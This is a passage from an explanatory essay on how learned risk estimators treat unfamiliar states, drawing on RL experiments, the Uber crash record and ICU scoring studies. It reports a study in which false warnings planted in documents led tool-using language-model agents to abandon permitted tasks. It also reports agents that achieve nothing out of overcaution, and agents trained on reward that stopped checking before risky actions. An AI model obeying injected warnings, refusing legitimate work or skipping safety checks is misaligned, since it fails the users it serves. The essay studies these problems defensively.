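The pattern has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool the network, the signal became stronger and the predictions moved away from the constant. In another network, which estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces moved the estimates towards the constant, but speckling them with noise raised the estimates, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can contain a feature that the network has learned to respond to. Kang and colleagues say that they can't yet predict when, or how far, a network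 will revert to the constant.

### What the average means for risk

None of these networks estimated the risk of failure, so the consequences for risk estimators are an inference. If 2 per cent of the training examples are failures, the best constant guess is 0.02. A network that reverts to it will rate an unfamiliar state as safe under any ordinary threshold, even though nobody chose a low default. If half of the examples are failures, the constant is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.15 blocks the state. Given the proof about borderline examples, the constant in the first case could be higher than 0.02, because failures may be much more common near the boundary than in the data as a whole.

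Balancing the data looks like a cheap way to get a high default. Lipton and colleagues train their fear model on equal numbers of danger states and safe states, which should give it a constant of about 0.5. But balancing also raises the estimates for familiar states. If failures really make up 2 per cent of the data, showing the network equal numbers of both multiplies the odds of failure by 49. A familiar state with a true risk of $p$ then gets an estimate of

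$$\frac{49p}{49p + (1-p)}$$

A true risk of 0.02 becomes an estimate of 0.5, and a true risk of 0.15 becomes 0.90. A designer must therefore raise the threshold to 0.90 to keep allowing familiar actions with a true risk of up to 0.15, but this also allows actions in unfamiliar states, where the estimate is a constant 0.5. Leaving the threshold at 0.15 blocks actions in unfamiliar states, but also blocks every familiar action with a true risk above about 0.004.

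Balancing the data adds no information about unfamiliar states. A network that reverts to the average in those states will block them only if the threshold, expressed as a true risk, is below the average failure rate in the original data. For a robot whose records are nearly all safe, the threshold would have to be very strict.

Ju and colleagues' critic for the four-legged robot partly tests the idea. Four fifths of each training batch came from a store of unsafe examples, so its constant should be around 0.8. If its estimates had drifted toward that value on uneven ground, it would have missed fewer falls and raised more false alarms. Instead, it missed more falls and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Uneven ground may be too mild a change to cause reversion, but the result is a reason not to rely on the training mix to set a default.

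### Making the average guess a cautious one

Kang and colleagues propose using reversion deliberately, by choosing a training task whose best constant guess is the cautious decision. In their example, a program sees an image and either names one of ten classes or abstains. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. A network learns to predict each option's reward, and the program picks the option with the highest prediction.

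Without looking at the image, any given class is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

Abstaining averages 0. As the predictions approach these averages, the program should abstain more often, and it did. An ordinary classifier, trained to pick the best option for each image, almost never abstained. Naming the right class always beats abstaining, so abstention was never the correct label in its training data, and its best constant guess gave abstention a probability of zero.

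On four datasets, the two programs earned about the same reward on familiar images, but the one that predicted rewards outperformed the other by more as the images became less familiar. Predicting rewards is appealing because it needs no detector and no examples of unfamiliar inputs, though Kang and colleagues don't present it as the best available method.

The trick works here because a blind guess is usually wrong. A robot's recorded actions are usually harmless, which reverses the result. Suppose an action earns +1 if it is harmless and −4 if it ends in failure, stopping earns 0, and 2 per cent of recorded actions failed. The average reward for acting is then

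$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-4) = 0.90$$

A network that reverts to the averages will therefore lead the robot to act. Stopping would be the better choice without information about the state only if the penalty exceeded 49. At that penalty, the robot would also stop in any familiar state with a risk above 2 per cent, so this is the earlier limit in another form.

All of these examples also use fixed labels. A safety critic learns partly from its own predictions, so its labels change during training, and so does the average it might revert to. Kang and colleagues leave such learners to future work.

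### Networks that stay confident

An older result suggests the opposite. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a common type, almost always give confident predictions far from their data. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive signals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a straight-line function in each. Moving away from the data in one direction eventually leads to a final region that never ends, where the output rises or falls in a straight line.

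For a risk network with a sigmoid, the straight line is in the log-odds of failure. Suppose a car's training data cover temperatures from 5 to 30 degrees, and crashes were slightly rarer on cool days. At 5 degrees the log-odds are −4, a risk of 1.8 per cent, and they fall by 0.1 for each degree of cooling. If the network continues this line, the log-odds at −20 degrees are −6.5, a risk of 0.15 per cent, so the estimate is lowest where the roads are icy. If crashes had been slightly more common on cool days, the estimate there would have been high. The default in this case depends on whether the line slopes up or down at the edge of the data.

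*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (the 2021 survey) qualifies this by noting that real inputs often have limits, so confidence cannot grow indefinitely. Pixel brightness has a maximum, for example, but a temperature of −20 degrees is well within the range a car may encounter.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that both findings are correct under different conditions. Networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, typically revert to a constant, and some network designs also keep the internal signals within bounds. Without those conditions, a network tends to continue its last straight line. Either way, it isn't calculating the true answer. The paper considers the constant more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible middling number arouses less suspicion than one that is visibly diverging.

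The difference in visibility may be smaller for risk, because a falling line ends up at a risk near zero, which makes the state look like an ordinary safe one. The distinction still helps in guessing which kind of error to expect. A critic that works from camera images is closer to the networks Kang and colleagues studied, while one that takes a dozen joint angles and speeds may behave more like the temperature example.

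Designers can limit runaway extrapolation by adding a single layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals within a layer. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows this for fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width. Without the normalisation, some training dataset always exists that makes the network's predictions grow pathologically large away from the data. But a bounded estimate can still be on the wrong side of the threshold. If the bound keeps the log-odds between −6 and 6, the estimated risk can be anything from 0.2 to 99.8 per cent.

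Hein and colleagues try to choose the default output directly. For bounded inputs, such as images, they train the network to be unsure about artificial examples far from the data. They search near each example for the input on which the network is most confident, and train on that. This greatly reduced confidence far from the data, with little effect on accuracy for familiar images. An unsure two-way classifier returns about 0.5, so a risk estimator trained this way would default to a value that counts as high risk under most thresholds. As with the conservative losses for unseen actions, the default holds only to the extent that the artificial examples resemble what the robot later meets.

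### Why cost estimates sink

Reinforcement learning adds a downward pull of its own, because a policy that tries to keep costs low tends to pick actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. If the errors $\epsilon$ average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a\big(Q(s,a)+\epsilon_a\big)\right] \le \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 2, with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages almost exactly 8. An agent that acts on the lowest estimate therefore underestimates the cost on average, even though each action's estimate is right on average.

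Bootstrapping then passes the error on to earlier states. If each step of an endless task adds a shortfall of 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total shortfall approaches 10.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in an agent that learns from stored experience and adjusts a penalty on cost during training. They periodically ran the current policy for 100 test episodes and compared the average cost with the critic's estimate. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agent did poorly at keeping the cost within its limit. A wrong estimate does extra damage here because it also controls the penalty. If the true cost is above the limit but the estimate is below it, the penalty shrinks when it should grow.

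Their remedy is CAL, which Li and colleagues later compared with COX-Q. Like Guo and colleagues' method, CAL adds the critics' disagreement to their average. Without this addition, the agent violated its limit much more often, and on two of the navigation tasks it never learned to stay within the limit.

In a robot-hopping task, the addition pushed the estimates above the true cost from the start, as intended, but in a navigation task where costs were rare, it didn't do so early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from rare costs. Critics trained on hardly any costs differ little in their estimates, so the correction may be smallest when the agent has the least data about danger.

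One could also remove the minimisation from training. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, do the equivalent for rewards, where maximisation pushes estimates upwards. Their network estimates the value of the recorded behaviour, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate only after training. They also train the network to rank recorded actions from successful episodes above the alternatives. Together, these changes reduced overestimation by orders of magnitude. A cost critic trained on recorded behaviour should similarly avoid the build-up of errors, although choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost at deployment would still favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

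### A memory for known dangers

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found the same bias in two more learning methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. They estimated each true cost from 1,000 episodes, and the critics' estimates were consistently and significantly too low across several tasks.

Their own method, MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the agent incurred a cost. It compresses each state into a short list of numbers and compares the current state with its ten nearest neighbours in the memory. The program adds an extra cost to the critic's training target:

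$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{d_i^2 + \xi}}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour and $\xi$ is 0.001. If all ten neighbours are at distance 0, the extra cost is 3.16. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, at 1 it is 0.10, and at 10 it is 0.01. (The program rescales these values before it uses them.)

MICE exceeded its cost limits less than the comparison methods while earning similar or better rewards, and its cost estimates were much closer to the true values. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the memory with a fixed extra cost for every state, but a uniform increase evidently isn't a substitute for information about where the danger is. Rewards fell, and an extra cost of 5 led to more violations than an extra cost of 3.

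The formula gives a high estimate to states near a remembered danger and adds almost nothing to the estimate for other states. A robot that has bumped into walls will assign high risk to states near walls. When it first comes to a staircase, its memory holds nothing similar, so the formula adds almost nothing. The default for a new kind of danger is therefore still the critic's extrapolation, with the usual downward pull on its estimates.

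The protection near known dangers is also temporary. The memory holds unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited, and the weight on the extra cost includes a factor that shrinks with every update. Gao and colleagues designed it to shrink so that the estimates would converge on the true costs. For driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive, they suggest filling the memory from existing records.

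### When a learned danger fades

A network can also forget a danger that the agent has already experienced. Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to isolate the problem. A player walks left or right on a slope and earns more reward the higher it stands, but it falls off and dies if it goes past the top. An ordinary agent quickly learns to turn back before the top. With further training, it starts always walking uphill and falls off again.

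Keeping all past experience would not solve this, because catastrophes would become a vanishingly small share of the network's training data. Showing the agent its catastrophes more often did not help either. With the separate fear model, every agent in the slope game stopped dying within 14 runs. But the warning has to start early enough. In a cart-and-pole balancing game, some fear models reacted only in the last five moves before the pole fell, too late to recover, and those agents kept failing.

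*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports forgetting in an agent trained on the Atari game Pong. The researchers designated the bottom of the screen a catastrophe zone and penalized the agent for entering it by more than it could ever win. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but never completely.

To find out why, they counted how often an agent attempted a catastrophic move when a filter always blocked such moves. They varied whether the network kept learning and whether the agent chose its moves partly at random.

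| Choice of moves | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. Switching off learning helped, but removing the randomness while the network was still learning did not.

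Forgetting may also lower the default for states the agent has never visited. Early in the Pong experiment, about one observation in 166 was of a catastrophe. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, about one in 100,000 was. If a risk network trained on these observations and reverted to their average on unfamiliar inputs, its default would fall from 0.6 per cent to 0.001 per cent. This is again an inference, but it suggests that an estimator could assign less risk to unfamiliar states because the agent had become better at avoiding known catastrophes.

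New examples of danger also take longer to collect as training proceeds. A person needed about four hours to watch the untrained Pong agent and label 120 catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting the same number from an agent that already avoided them would take 110 days.

They therefore used a separate network as the filter. For the first few hours, a person blocked the agent's catastrophic moves, and the network learned to imitate those decisions. It then took over the blocking without further training. In Pong it blocked every catastrophe, even for an agent that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone.

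Freezing a filter prevents forgetting, but it also preserves the filter's errors about unseen states. In the game Road Runner, where the player has to escape from a coyote, dying on the first level let the agent replay it and collect more points. An early version of the filter blocked the usual ways of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen and wait in the corner for the coyote. The filter did not block this, presumably because that position looked unlike the others. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no filter. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the filter, which cut the rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001.

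## What it costs to treat the unknown as dangerous

A risk estimator that rates unfamiliar states as dangerous will sometimes be wrong, and these errors cause four problems. The agent may never try states that would have proved safe. If the estimate is high everywhere, it can't guide the policy toward safer states. The agent leaves tasks unfinished. And people can exploit its caution by making a safe situation look risky.

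Blocking actions that really are dangerous need not reduce an agent's long-run reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent learning behind a perfect filter can eventually earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails. A perfect filter overrides an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever. The proof assumes that such a filter exists and that the agent starts inside this set.

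They also tested approximate filters on a simulated car. One simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely. The car had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and its reward matched or exceeded that of an unfiltered agent. On the task of driving fast around a circle, the filtered agent also learned faster, probably because it spent no time on crashes.

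A filter can be this permissive only if it can distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. In states that were never visited it usually can't, so it has to let some dangerous actions through or block some safe ones. The four drawbacks come mostly from blocking safe actions.

### States the agent never tries

The main argument for a low default is that a high one discourages exploration. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can happen even if nobody sets a high default. The agent receives heavy penalties for early failures, the network generalizes them to states the agent hasn't tried, and the agent stops exploring. Later data then come from a small, familiar area and do little to correct the estimates.

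The demonstration uses a grid that represents an island. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the water, which brings a penalty and ends the episode. An ordinary agent came to predict low rewards almost everywhere, and it stepped back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out. A second agent, which also received each cell's distance from the nearest water, explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

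Most agents have no such measurement, so Mani and colleagues train a network to predict it. After each episode, the program labels every visited state with the number of steps the agent then took to reach an unsafe state. If the agent never reached one, the label is a fixed maximum of 40 or 80 steps, depending on the task. The network learns how likely each label is for a given state, and the policy receives this prediction along with the state.

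Suppose a state appears ten times in the data. Failure followed after one step in two cases, after three steps in five, and not at all in the other three. The ideal prediction is 0.2 for one step, 0.5 for three steps and 0.3 for the maximum number of steps. A conventional risk estimate would reduce this to 0.7, the same as for a state where failure usually comes 30 steps later and the agent has plenty of time to turn around. When Mani and colleagues gave the policy a single probability of failure instead of a distribution like this, its performance didn't improve.

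They added the prediction to several existing algorithms. The table shows the results for CPO, which restricts each policy update to keep the expected cost within a limit.

| Task and measures | CPO | CPO with predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand (reward / drops in training) | 4,154 / 6,667 | 7,176 / 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic (success / total cost in training) | 9% / 2,715 | 47% / 1,997 |
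| PointGoal1 (reward / cost per 100 steps) | 6.25 / 1.61 | 11.63 / 1.49 |
| PointButton1 (reward / cost per 100 steps) | 0.91 / 1.64 | 2.21 / 1.53 |

Reward rose and failures fell on every task, so at least some of CPO's caution had not made it safer. Three other algorithms also improved on every measure, though often by less than the variation between runs. Even the 47 per cent success rate in driving has a spread of 34 points over five runs.

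Simpler fixes worked badly. Resetting the agent partway through training, a known remedy for the lasting influence of early experience, caused many more failures on the island without improving performance much. Tightening the cost limit made CPO more conservative, and with a limit of 0.01 on the pen task, the hand didn't move at all.

The method describes known dangers more precisely, but it doesn't settle what to assume about new ones. For a state unlike any in the data, the predicted distance is again whatever the network extrapolates. Mani and colleagues also acknowledge that the start of a long path to unavoidable failure would look safe, because the failure is too many steps away.

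Caution about risk may reduce performance little if something else keeps the agent exploring. SOOPER combines a penalty for uncertainty with an exploration bonus, and Wendl and colleagues varied both. When the exploration bonus was too small, the agent explored too little to expand its safe region. But on a task where a cart had to swing up a pole, a larger penalty for uncertainty kept the agent within its limit with no significant loss of performance.

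### An estimate that is high everywhere

Many agents improve their policy by following the slope of their critics' estimates, shifting each action toward higher estimated reward and lower estimated risk. Suppose the estimated risk is 0.1 for steering left, 0.3 for going straight and 0.7 for steering right. Adding 0.2 to all three leaves the slope unchanged, but if training raises all three to 0.95, the policy can no longer learn from them that left is safer.

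Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that conservative critics, whose training deliberately overestimates risk, tend to flatten their estimates in this way. Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) applies the conservative penalty mainly where the critic is both uncertain and expects a high cost. It measures uncertainty for each recorded state and action as

$$u = g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i\,g_i^\top + \delta I\Big)^{-1} g$$

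Here $g$ is a list of how strongly each network weight affects the estimate for this example, $g_i$ is the same list for example $i$ in the training batch, and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If the network had only one weight and the batch held 100 identical examples, $u$ would be about 0.01 for each, so $u$ works roughly like one divided by a count. For an example unlike any other in the batch, $u$ is close to 1.

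The weight on the penalty is $\log(1+u)$, doubled if the estimated cost is above the batch average. It is therefore about 0.01 for a common, cheap example and 1.39 for a unique, costly one. (The loss as printed has the opposite sign from the one the method needs: it would lower the estimated cost of alternative actions. This may be a misprint.)

A second step tries to reduce the uncertainty by moving the estimates for the most uncertain recorded examples towards the costs of nearby examples where the critic is confident, with closer neighbours counting more. If one neighbour at distance 1 has a cost of 0 and another at distance 3 has a cost of 0.2, the estimate moves towards 0.05. This makes sense where costs change gradually, but it could hide a narrow hazard between two safe places.

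Both steps start from recorded states, so USC's estimate for a never-visited state depends on how the network extrapolates, as it does with the conservative losses described earlier.

Bethell and colleagues compared the slope of each critic's estimates with the true slope in CarGoal2, where a simulated car drives to a goal among 20 hazards. The mean squared error was 0.10 for USC, 0.58 for a plain safety critic and 1.95 for a conservative one. This supports the claim that uniform caution distorts the slope, but the distortion seems to have done little damage, because the agent with the conservative critic earned more reward than the one with the plain critic and had a slightly lower safety cost.

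The results during training, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

| Task (cost limit) | No critic (reward / cost) | Plain critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
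| FetchReach (5) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The abstract's headline figure is a reduction of about 40 per cent in safety violations. On CarButton1, where the car has to press the right button among hazards, that figure compares USC with the agent that has no safety critic. The conservative critic had a lower cost there than USC, 5.57 against 6.01, but earned less reward. The reported spreads are 2.63 and 2.13, so the difference in cost could easily be chance.

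On CarButton2, the plain critic lost the most reward of the four agents and was the only one to stay within the cost limit. In HalfCheetah, where a running robot has to keep below a set speed, the conservative critic's average cost was 27 times the cost limit and well above the plain critic's. Training a critic to overestimate cost therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent cautious, and an agent with a plain critic can be very timid. USC balanced reward and cost best overall in these tests, but the results are weak evidence that flat estimates held the other agents back.

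### Tasks left unfinished

Most of the runs that UNISafe kept from failing timed out instead. Bethell and colleagues report a similar result in a longer version of their paper, after running each of their trained agents ten times on the two button tasks. The comparison included a PID Lagrangian agent, which adjusts a penalty on cost as it learns.

| Agent | CarButton1 (success / cost) | CarButton2 (success / cost) |
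|---|---|---|
| PID Lagrangian | 0% / 0 | 0% / 0 |
| Plain critic | 50% / 0 | 0% / 0 |
| Conservative critic | 70% / 7.90 | 80% / 14.10 |
| USC | 100% / 15.90 | 100% / 13.60 |

The PID Lagrangian agent and the plain critic both had perfect cost scores, but the PID Lagrangian agent never pressed the right button, and the plain critic pressed it in only five of 20 runs. Neither had conservative training, so ordinary penalties on cost are enough to produce an agent that achieves nothing.

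USC finished every run, but its average cost was about three times the limit of 5. Dividing the cost by the success rate gives a fairer comparison with the conservative critic. On CarButton1, the cost per success was 11.3 with the conservative critic and 15.9 with USC. On CarButton2, it was 17.6 with the conservative critic and 13.6 with USC. With only ten runs and very wide spreads, neither critic is clearly better.

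The harm a false alarm does depends on how the robot responds. Ju and colleagues describe false alarms from a version of their four-legged robot's filter that uses a simplified model of the robot's movements. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the predicted safety sometimes dropped to about 0.5 while the true value stayed near 1. These drops coincided with spikes in the critics' disagreement, and they led the filter to change the robot's actions unnecessarily. A small correction to a step may do almost no harm, but halting at each spike could have kept the robot from making progress.

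### When others exploit the caution

If a machine stops whenever something looks risky, anyone who can make a scene look risky can stop it. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) examines this weakness in the planning software of self-driving cars, searching for situations in which an attacker could cause needless emergency stops or make a car block the road. The paper notes that companies' vehicles had already been overcautious in this way without any attack.

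Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, studied the same problem in tool-using agents, which are language models that can read documents and take actions such as publishing a report. Xiao planted false warnings in untrusted sources that the agents read. The official records showed no restriction, so the agents should have continued, checking first if necessary. Xiao measured how often an agent completed a task without the warning but failed to do so with it.

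Across 51 tasks, this happened 10 to 27 per cent of the time with normal instructions, depending on the model. When Xiao added a general instruction to put caution first, the range rose to 41 to 86 per cent. The model that had resisted false warnings best, at 9.8 per cent, became the most vulnerable, at 86.3 per cent. It still completed 96 per cent of the tasks that had no warning, so a test without an attacker would have shown no loss of performance. Another model got worse on ordinary tasks, completing 71 per cent instead of 88.

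The agents also didn't always stop for the right reasons. In a small test of seven tasks where the restriction was real, one model held back every time the text was worded as a warning and never when it only stated the facts. The difference was smaller in the other two models, and it didn't appear consistently in a second group of tasks.

Xiao had the agents check a warning against official records or the underlying content before giving up. On 15 tasks with false warnings, this raised completion from 13 to 100 per cent for one model, from 27 to 100 per cent for another, and from 33 to 73 per cent for the third. The remedy depends on records that the attacker can't alter. Most of these figures come from a single run per task.

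A robot could use a similar check. If its camera image looks strange but the readings from a second, independent sensor are normal, it might slow down and look again before it halts.

### When stopping is worth it

Defenders of caution reply that a robot can resume an unfinished task but can't undo a crash. Ju and colleagues make a similar argument for their fall predictor, saying that in high-risk settings missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

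Suppose an action has a probability $p$ of ending in a failure that costs $L$, while stopping costs $D$. Acting costs $pL$ on average, so stopping is better if

$$p > \frac{D}{L}$$

If a stop costs 5 and a crash costs 5,000, the robot should stop at any risk above 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows the risk in an unfamiliar state, but it would take a lot of evidence to be confident that it is below 0.1 per cent, so a high default estimate makes sense here. If the stop blocks a production line and costs 1,000, the robot should stop only if the risk exceeds 20 per cent.

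The reply therefore holds if stopping does little harm compared with a crash. Stopping must also be safe, as it was for Oh and colleagues' simulated car, and the robot must be able to resume, which Cao and Bansal's arm often couldn't do.

False alarms also add up, because most situations are safe. Let $q$ be the share of episodes that are really unsafe, $m$ the share of those that a predictor misses, and $f$ the share of safe episodes in which it raises a false alarm. Ignoring the cost of justified stops, the average cost per episode is

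$$q\,m\,L + (1-q)\,f\,D$$

The error rates from Ju and colleagues' flat-ground test can go into this formula: 8.0 per cent missed and 7.4 per cent false alarms for their predictor, against 16.8 and 1.6 for SafeFall. (Ju and colleagues call a missed danger a "false positive", as does *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, because "positive" means safe in both papers. Many other papers use the term for a false alarm.) The more cautious predictor is cheaper if

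$$\frac{L}{D} > 0.66 \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

| Share of episodes that are unsafe | How many false alarms a fall must outweigh |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.66 |
| 1 in 100 | 65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 660 |

The error rates on uneven ground give almost the same thresholds. If a fall is as bad as 200 needless stops, the cautious predictor is the better choice when one episode in 100 is unsafe, but not when one in 1,000 is.

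The reply is weaker still when the situation recurs, because a robot that survives a trial can use what it learned each time. Suppose a stop costs 5, a crash costs 5,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the action always fails. One trial then has a lower expected cost than always stopping if the robot will meet the situation at least 11 times. If the crash costs 5 million, because it might injure somebody, the robot must meet the situation more than 10,000 times. Supervising the trial so that a failure does less harm lowers that number.

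Checking first is often better than either acting or refusing. Suppose one situation in ten is dangerous, and the penalties are 100 for a failure, 5 for refusing, and 1 for a check that always reveals the danger. Acting without checking has an average penalty of 10. Checking, and refusing only when there is danger, has an average penalty of $1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.5$.

But agents don't necessarily learn to check. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to carry out real-world tasks safely, describes tests in which acting directly caused harm in about 10 per cent of episodes. In the rest, acting directly was harmless and earned more reward than checking first. Untrained agents sometimes checked, but training on average reward made them check less and less. On one benchmark, all three models ended up violating the safety constraint in almost every risky episode. The paper attributes this to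 a reward that overstates how satisfied users are with risky behaviour. Setting the penalty for failure at 10 instead of 100 in the calculation above has the same effect, because the average penalty for acting directly is then only 1, which makes it look better than checking.

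## Harm done outside the laboratory when missing data was read as safety

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and laboratories, where a wrong default usually causes nothing worse than a failed run. Official reports and medical studies describe the effects of low defaults elsewhere. These records can show that a default contributed to a bad outcome, but not how often this happens, because nobody investigates the many drives on which an unrecognised object stays put, as the software assumed it would.

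### A pedestrian with no predicted path

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in the seconds before the crash.

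The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as moving along the lane. Two rules made the default risk estimate low.

- An object classed as "other" had no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
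- When an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
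| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her class, it erased her past positions and treated her as a new object that was standing still. When it kept a class long enough to predict movement, it assumed that she would follow the lane like a vehicle or a bicycle. The sensors had followed her for more than four seconds as she walked towards the car's lane, but the software discarded that data and applied its default for objects with no history.

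The lost time mattered because the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 miles per hour. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but its limit on sudden changes meant it took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. The car would have travelled about 26 metres in those 1.4 seconds and another 16 before it stopped. The NTSB's figures imply that it was about 48 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, so it could still have stopped. At 1.5 seconds it was about 26 metres away, which was too close to stop.

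Because of another design choice, the car covered most of the remaining distance without braking. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond those limits, the system withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber's group had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid the woman, and the design didn't allow hard braking just to soften a collision. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit her at 39 miles per hour.

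The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than the default. She was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. The contributing factors included the group's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, its poor supervision of operators, the woman's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight. The NTSB also found that the group did not adequately manage the risk from the system's limitations, including the system's inability to classify the woman and predict her path. These limitations affected ordinary situations too, since operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

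After the crash, the group changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, left the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking switched on, and put a second operator in each car. In the group's own simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation tested the new version as a whole, so it doesn't show how much keeping past positions helped. The group reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45.

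Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) is a more recent official record and involves something closer to a learned risk estimate. It describes how a driverless Waymo car could hit a pole standing within the road if the pole was in the car's intended path, the software gave it a low "damage score", and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the driving surface. Waymo updated the software and the map on every affected car. The case shows that underestimating damage can let a car drive at a solid object. It is weaker evidence about defaults for missing data, because software can also underestimate the danger of an object it has plenty of data on.

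### Unmeasured values in intensive care

Hospitals use severity scores to estimate how likely intensive-care patients are to die. The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, with higher scores for worse function. APACHE, another family of scores, also adds points for abnormal measurements. A common rule is to count unmeasured values as normal, which adds no points.

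This rule goes back to the original publication of APACHE II, according to *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model*, a paper on comparing intensive-care registries. *The SOFA Score* reports that SOFA's developers initially filled in a single missing value using the patient's earlier values instead. Sepsis-3, a later consensus paper, recommended assuming a score of zero unless the patient is known to have had an organ problem beforehand.

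In *Missing Data Methods for Intensive Care Unit SOFA Scores in Electronic Health Records Studies*, each additional SOFA point multiplied the odds of dying in hospital by 1.21 among patients who had spent at least four days on a ventilator. If a patient's liver function warrants 3 points but is scored 0 because nobody measured it, the estimated odds would be too low by a factor of $1.21^3$, or 1.77. A true risk of 40 per cent would then be estimated as 27 per cent.

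The standardised mortality ratio is the number of deaths in a large group divided by the number the score predicted, so a ratio of 1.10 means 110 deaths for every 100 predicted. *Impact of Missing Physiologic Data on Performance of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score 3* (2017) calculated it for 107,310 admissions to 63 Swedish units. About 41 per cent of the admissions lacked at least one value. The ratio was 0.92 with nothing missing, 1.05 with one value missing and 1.10 with two. For the same number of deaths, the score therefore predicted 16 per cent fewer when two values were missing than when none were. *Impact of Missing Values* (Hayakawa, Uchino and colleagues, 2024) found the same trend among 61,357 patients in 57 Japanese units.

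These studies measure prediction errors, not injuries to patients. The most direct harm is to comparisons between hospitals. In the Japanese data, units that left more values unrecorded had higher mortality ratios under APACHE III, so they looked worse at keeping patients alive than they were.

### Does a missing test mean a healthy patient?

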